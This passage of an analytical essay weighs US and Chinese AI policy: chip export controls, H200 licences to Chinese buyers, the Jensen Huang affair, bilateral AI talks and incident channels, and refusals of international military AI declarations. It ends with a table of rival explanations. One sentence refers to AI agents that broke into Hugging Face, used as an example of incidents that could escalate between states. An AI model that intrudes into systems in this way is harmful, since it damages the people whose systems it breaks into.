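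Denying chips to China has cost American companies a lot of money. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, complained in May 2025 that the controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from almost 95 per cent to 50. Presidents from both parties accepted that loss, and their willingness to do so is the best evidence for the claim in either country's record. The official reason was that China could use the chips for its armed forces, which is also the reason Powell gives for a state to guard a gain.

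The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's leading models in June 2026 extended denial from chips to finished systems, but it is a less clear case of seeking relative advantage. Foreign users include people in allied countries, and rivalry with China alone is no reason to shut them out. Anthropic had announced Mythos only two months earlier, so fear of misuse is at least as good an explanation.

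China has restricted exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced his new tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of them. In October it announced wider controls, with case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. It suspended these for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met. The timing suggests that Beijing wanted to bargain over tariffs and chips more than it wanted to slow American AI. According to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026), fear of a rare-earth ban is still one argument in Washington against tougher chip rules.

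DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Pentagon. A state guarding its position might be expected to keep such models to itself. The claim can explain their release if the free models hurt American companies more than they help them. Suppose a free Chinese model earns its maker 5 in related business and costs American companies 30 in lost sales. The absolute gain is only 5, but the relative gain is 35. A commercial explanation is simpler. A company with few chips can't serve the whole world from its own data centres, and publishing the model attracts users abroad who might not trust a Chinese service with their data.

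The American government also supports open models. The Action Plan encourages them, and Head Topics reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Trump and Vice-President Vance backed Huang in November 2026 partly because they saw him as a protector of American open models. So neither government is trying to keep every capable model from the other.

### Why sell chips to a rival?

In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, one tier below its best chip, to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures. From December to May, Chinese buyers and their suppliers had sought 3.4 million H200s and comparable chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. The Commerce Department approved about 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI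 Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has named all four as alleged military-backed companies.

Roughly ten companies had clearance to buy the 879,000 chips, so the chips could not all work on one job. If they could, they would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three days, on the same assumptions as the earlier treaty example. Even divided among those companies, this is a great deal of computing power to license to a rival.

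The sales can be defended on grounds of relative advantage. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that Washington wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" while keeping the best chips at home. Croucher (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*. A Chinese laboratory that builds on Nvidia's products pays an American company, trains its engineers on American tools and finds it expensive to switch. If Nvidia left the Chinese market, that money would go to Chinese chipmakers, which would later compete with Nvidia everywhere.

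Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads the camp that would rather cut China off. Croucher notes that this camp only has to show that controls would delay China and raise its costs, not that they would stop it for good.

A small example shows what divides the two camps. Suppose a year of sales immediately adds 3 units to China's AI capability, but also takes orders away from Chinese chipmakers, which sets China back 1 unit for every year it keeps relying on Nvidia. The United States gains only if the reliance lasts more than three years. If Beijing guarantees its chipmakers orders anyway, China suffers no setback, and the United States has sold it 3 units of capability and gained only money. Someone who expects AI to be decisive within two years should oppose the sales even if Lutnick is right about addiction.

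Beijing has behaved more like the second case. After Lutnick's remark, Chinese regulators pressed companies to stop ordering the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, reportedly because they found his words insulting. Nvidia later told investors that Beijing had restricted purchases of the H200s Washington had approved, and that shipments of them made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists the approved orders as "not shipped". Nvidia says it has now stopped shipping H200s to China. The concession has therefore done America little harm so far, mostly because China declined it.

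China's refusal of Nvidia's chips may support the claim better than anything Washington did. Chinese companies wanted to buy them, but the government held the companies back, which looks like a state giving up a gain now to avoid depending on a rival later. Keohane's alternative explanation also applies here, since Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers profit when their customers can't buy from Nvidia.

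Washington had little to gain financially from the chip sales. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 879,000 chips would bring in about $26 billion. The government's 25 per cent fee would be about $6.6 billion, or roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of a year's federal revenue. The companies keep the rest, so they had far more to gain than the Treasury did.

Nvidia's influence is easy to trace. Huang met Trump in July 2025, days before Nvidia said it could resume sales of the H20 chip, which the administration had blocked in April. He was at the summits in Beijing in May 2026 and Washington in September. The Straits Times' *Who are the winners and losers from the Jensen Huang affair* reports that he boarded Air Force One on the way to Beijing and then briefed people there in fluent Mandarin. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* says that business figures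 close to Trump, including Huang, helped steer the administration towards a more lenient policy.

Events in November 2026 provide a rough test of that influence. Huang resigned on 12 November amid reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over whether it passed Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies doing so. The rule on rented computing came out four days later. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Commerce described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside the export rules.

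The departure of Huang, the policy's chief opponent, may not be the only reason it hardened. The scandal had also drawn attention to smuggling, and midterm elections that month had shown that voters were unhappy with the AI industry. The controls also kept tightening after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, the same day Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

Trump gave more than one reason for rescuing Huang. Head Topics' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang After Trump Pressure Amid China Spy Concerns* reports that he feared Huang might go to work in China, which is a concern about relative position. It also reports that he worried about the stock market, since Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in value in six weeks. Trump's investment accounts, which he says independent advisers control, also held Nvidia shares. Tatlow (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and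 for US national security*, thinks the episode may tie the company more closely to the American state as the world divides into one set of technology for democracies and another for authoritarian countries.

The leniency may also have been meant to protect the trade truce with China. Bessent complained on television that his department and three others had wanted Megaspeed on the blacklist for months, but "Commerce has the pen" (Mollman 2026, *Nvidia scandal deals blow to Trump's tariff strategy*). Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides.

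The licences look like a compromise. Commerce approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips, whereas a government set on making China dependent on American chips would have approved most of them, and one set on denying China the chips would have approved none. Under Commerce's January 2026 rule, a company may ship to China no more than half of what it ships of the same product to American customers, so officials were still watching the gap between the two countries while they allowed the sales.

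This counts against the strong version of the claim. Officials who wanted to sell chips to China and officials who wanted to refuse could both argue that their policy improved America's position, so the claim didn't predict which side would win. Access to the president, the share price and the truce seem to have influenced the outcome considerably. The weak version still holds, because nobody in the administration proposed selling China the best chips.

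### Is China racing toward AGI?

American arguments for speed usually assume that China is trying to build AGI or superintelligence first. People who study China disagree about this.

Those who think China is racing toward AGI can point to what Chinese executives say. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the company was working toward artificial superintelligence and planned to invest at least 380 billion yuan over three years. Officials have used similar language. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the city of Beijing soon published measures to promote it. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writing with a colleague, have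 argued that American observers focus too narrowly on large language models, and that China is also approaching AGI by other routes, such as AI that learns by acting in the physical world.

The Chinese phrase is part of the problem, because it can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese government effort to reach AGI first, and that talk of a race could cause one. The AI Plus plan supports his view. The chip licences also support it slightly, since the approved buyers included a carmaker and a ride-hailing company as well as the leading AI developers.

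Beijing's refusal of the H200 is stronger evidence on his side, because it suggests that Beijing expects a long contest. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would surely have let its laboratories buy every good chip on offer and worried about dependence afterwards. But some Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad, and the American director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said in November that China had obtained top Nvidia chips despite the controls. Such alternatives would make it easier for Beijing to refuse the H200.

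The evidence is hard to interpret partly because China has so little computing power. A country with 15 per cent of the world's AI clusters would do well to concentrate on cheap, widely used models whether or not it wanted to build AGI. Beijing might choose differently if it had as many chips as the United States.

Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but there is much less evidence that the central government has organised itself around that aim. In the United States, too, companies do most of the work, but the president says openly that he wants to win. Segal adds that the Communist Party firmly controls Chinese technology firms, so it could turn their efforts into a national project faster than Washington could, if it chose to.

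If China mainly wants AI to be widely used, it would lose little from a limit on the most powerful models, and the two countries may be closer to the trust dilemma described earlier than American officials believe. If those officials are wrong about China's aims, they may still act on their mistake, as American officials did over the missile gap.

### What the two governments have agreed

Talks between the two governments began before Trump's second term. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments made the agreement public.

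Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and Xi came to Washington in September. Bessent met Chinese officials beforehand for trade consultations, which included "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting by November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

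The United States and China use different names for AI. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Three days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun referred to "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as reported in Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

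Neither side loses ground to the other by setting up an incident channel, which fits the third prediction, but fear of accidents explains the channel equally well. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into a Chinese power company, Beijing would see an attack from American servers and might retaliate before anyone knew what had happened. Bessent has said that later talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government.

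On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York before a second round of travel to China. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) covers the AI talks alongside the trade talks, which include favourable tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This exchange would test the claim better than the hotline, because a method for finding a model's weaknesses also reveals something about what the tester's own models can do. If the United States shares useful methods, it will have given up a little of its lead for safety.

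Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and of "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

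VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding on human control, so the public evidence for it is Bessent's account. The 2024 nuclear agreement was narrower, but both governments put it in writing. It is also unclear what either military would now have to do differently. Seven weeks before the meeting, Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones, and the understanding restricts it only if its actions count as "major". Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's advice unless someone defines which decisions people must make.

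Commanders in both countries want weapons they can direct, so they already want what the understanding calls for. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition", but also said in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he regarded American laboratories at the frontier as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

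### What they have refused

The two governments were less willing to sign a public text with other countries. In February 2026, at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration of 20 principles. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and thorough testing. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. According to Reuters, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma over such limits.

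The declaration was not binding, so signing it would have constrained the two countries very little, and their refusals don't quite fit the claim. Both had endorsed a milder text at the first of these summits, in The Hague in 2023. The United States also endorsed the next one, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. American military needs can't have changed much between 2024 and 2026, but the president had changed, and Trump's administration dislikes international rules in general. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it also declined to sign a broad statement on inclusive AI that China signed. That September a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

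Trump's own reasons are mixed. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, which closely matches the fourth prediction. On the November trip he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The Fox News remark is about wealth, and a president with no rival could have made it. After returning, he repeated his slogan that whoever wins AI wins.

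China presents itself as a supporter of global rules. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested basing it in Shanghai. After the September summit, Guo again called for the UN to have a central role in a "fairer and more equitable" system.

These proposals would require China to give up little and might benefit it considerably. In the 2023 initiative, China objected to technological monopolies and to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, which is how it sees American export controls. Developing countries would have most of the votes in a UN body, and many of them use or want cheap Chinese technology. A government that cared only about safety would be more likely to start by limiting the most dangerous systems. China may still believe in its proposals, since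 poorer countries do have a fair complaint about being left out.

Chinese officials have said less about slowing down. Sixteen days after Amodei published his call to pace the frontier, Guo offered continued exchanges and a larger UN role, but not a slower pace. Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Andrew Yao, who won computing's Turing Award, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

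As the last section showed, a country that is behind has a reason to reject a freeze, so the claim predicts China's silence. But we would also expect silence from a government that wants AI in its factories and doesn't think AGI is close. Both governments do seem to doubt that the other would keep to a limit, and neither has offered inspections.

### The acts and their rival explanations

The third column gives the best explanation that doesn't depend on the other country's position.

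| Act | The claim's prediction | Best rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Support AI at home. Fits. | Growth |
| Chinese chip fund and AI Plus plan | Support AI at home. Fits. | Growth, with a shrinking workforce |
| US chip controls, 2022–2026 | Deny inputs, even at a cost. Fits well. | Domestic politics, since both parties want to look tough on China |
| US licences for H200 sales | Refuse, unless sales create lasting dependence. Fits poorly. | Commercial lobbying, helped by the trade truce |
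| Chinese limits on buying H200s | Avoid depending on a rival. Fits well. | Commercial lobbying by Chinese chipmakers |
| Suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Shut out China but not allies. Fits in part. | Fear of accidents and misuse |
| Chinese open-weight models | Keep the best models, unless free ones hurt American companies more. Unclear. | Growth, through users abroad |
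| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Accept talks that cost no position. Fits. | Fear of accidents |
| Understanding on human control, November 2026 | Accept, since no army has to change its plans. Fits. | Fear of accidents |
| US and Chinese refusal of the 2026 military AI declaration | Refuse limits others could evade. Fits, though the text was not binding. | Domestic politics, at least in the United States |
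| Trump's opposition to international regulation | Refuse limits that could narrow the lead. Fits. | Growth |
| Chinese proposals for global governance | Favour rules that constrain the leader more. Fits. | Growth, through markets in developing countries |
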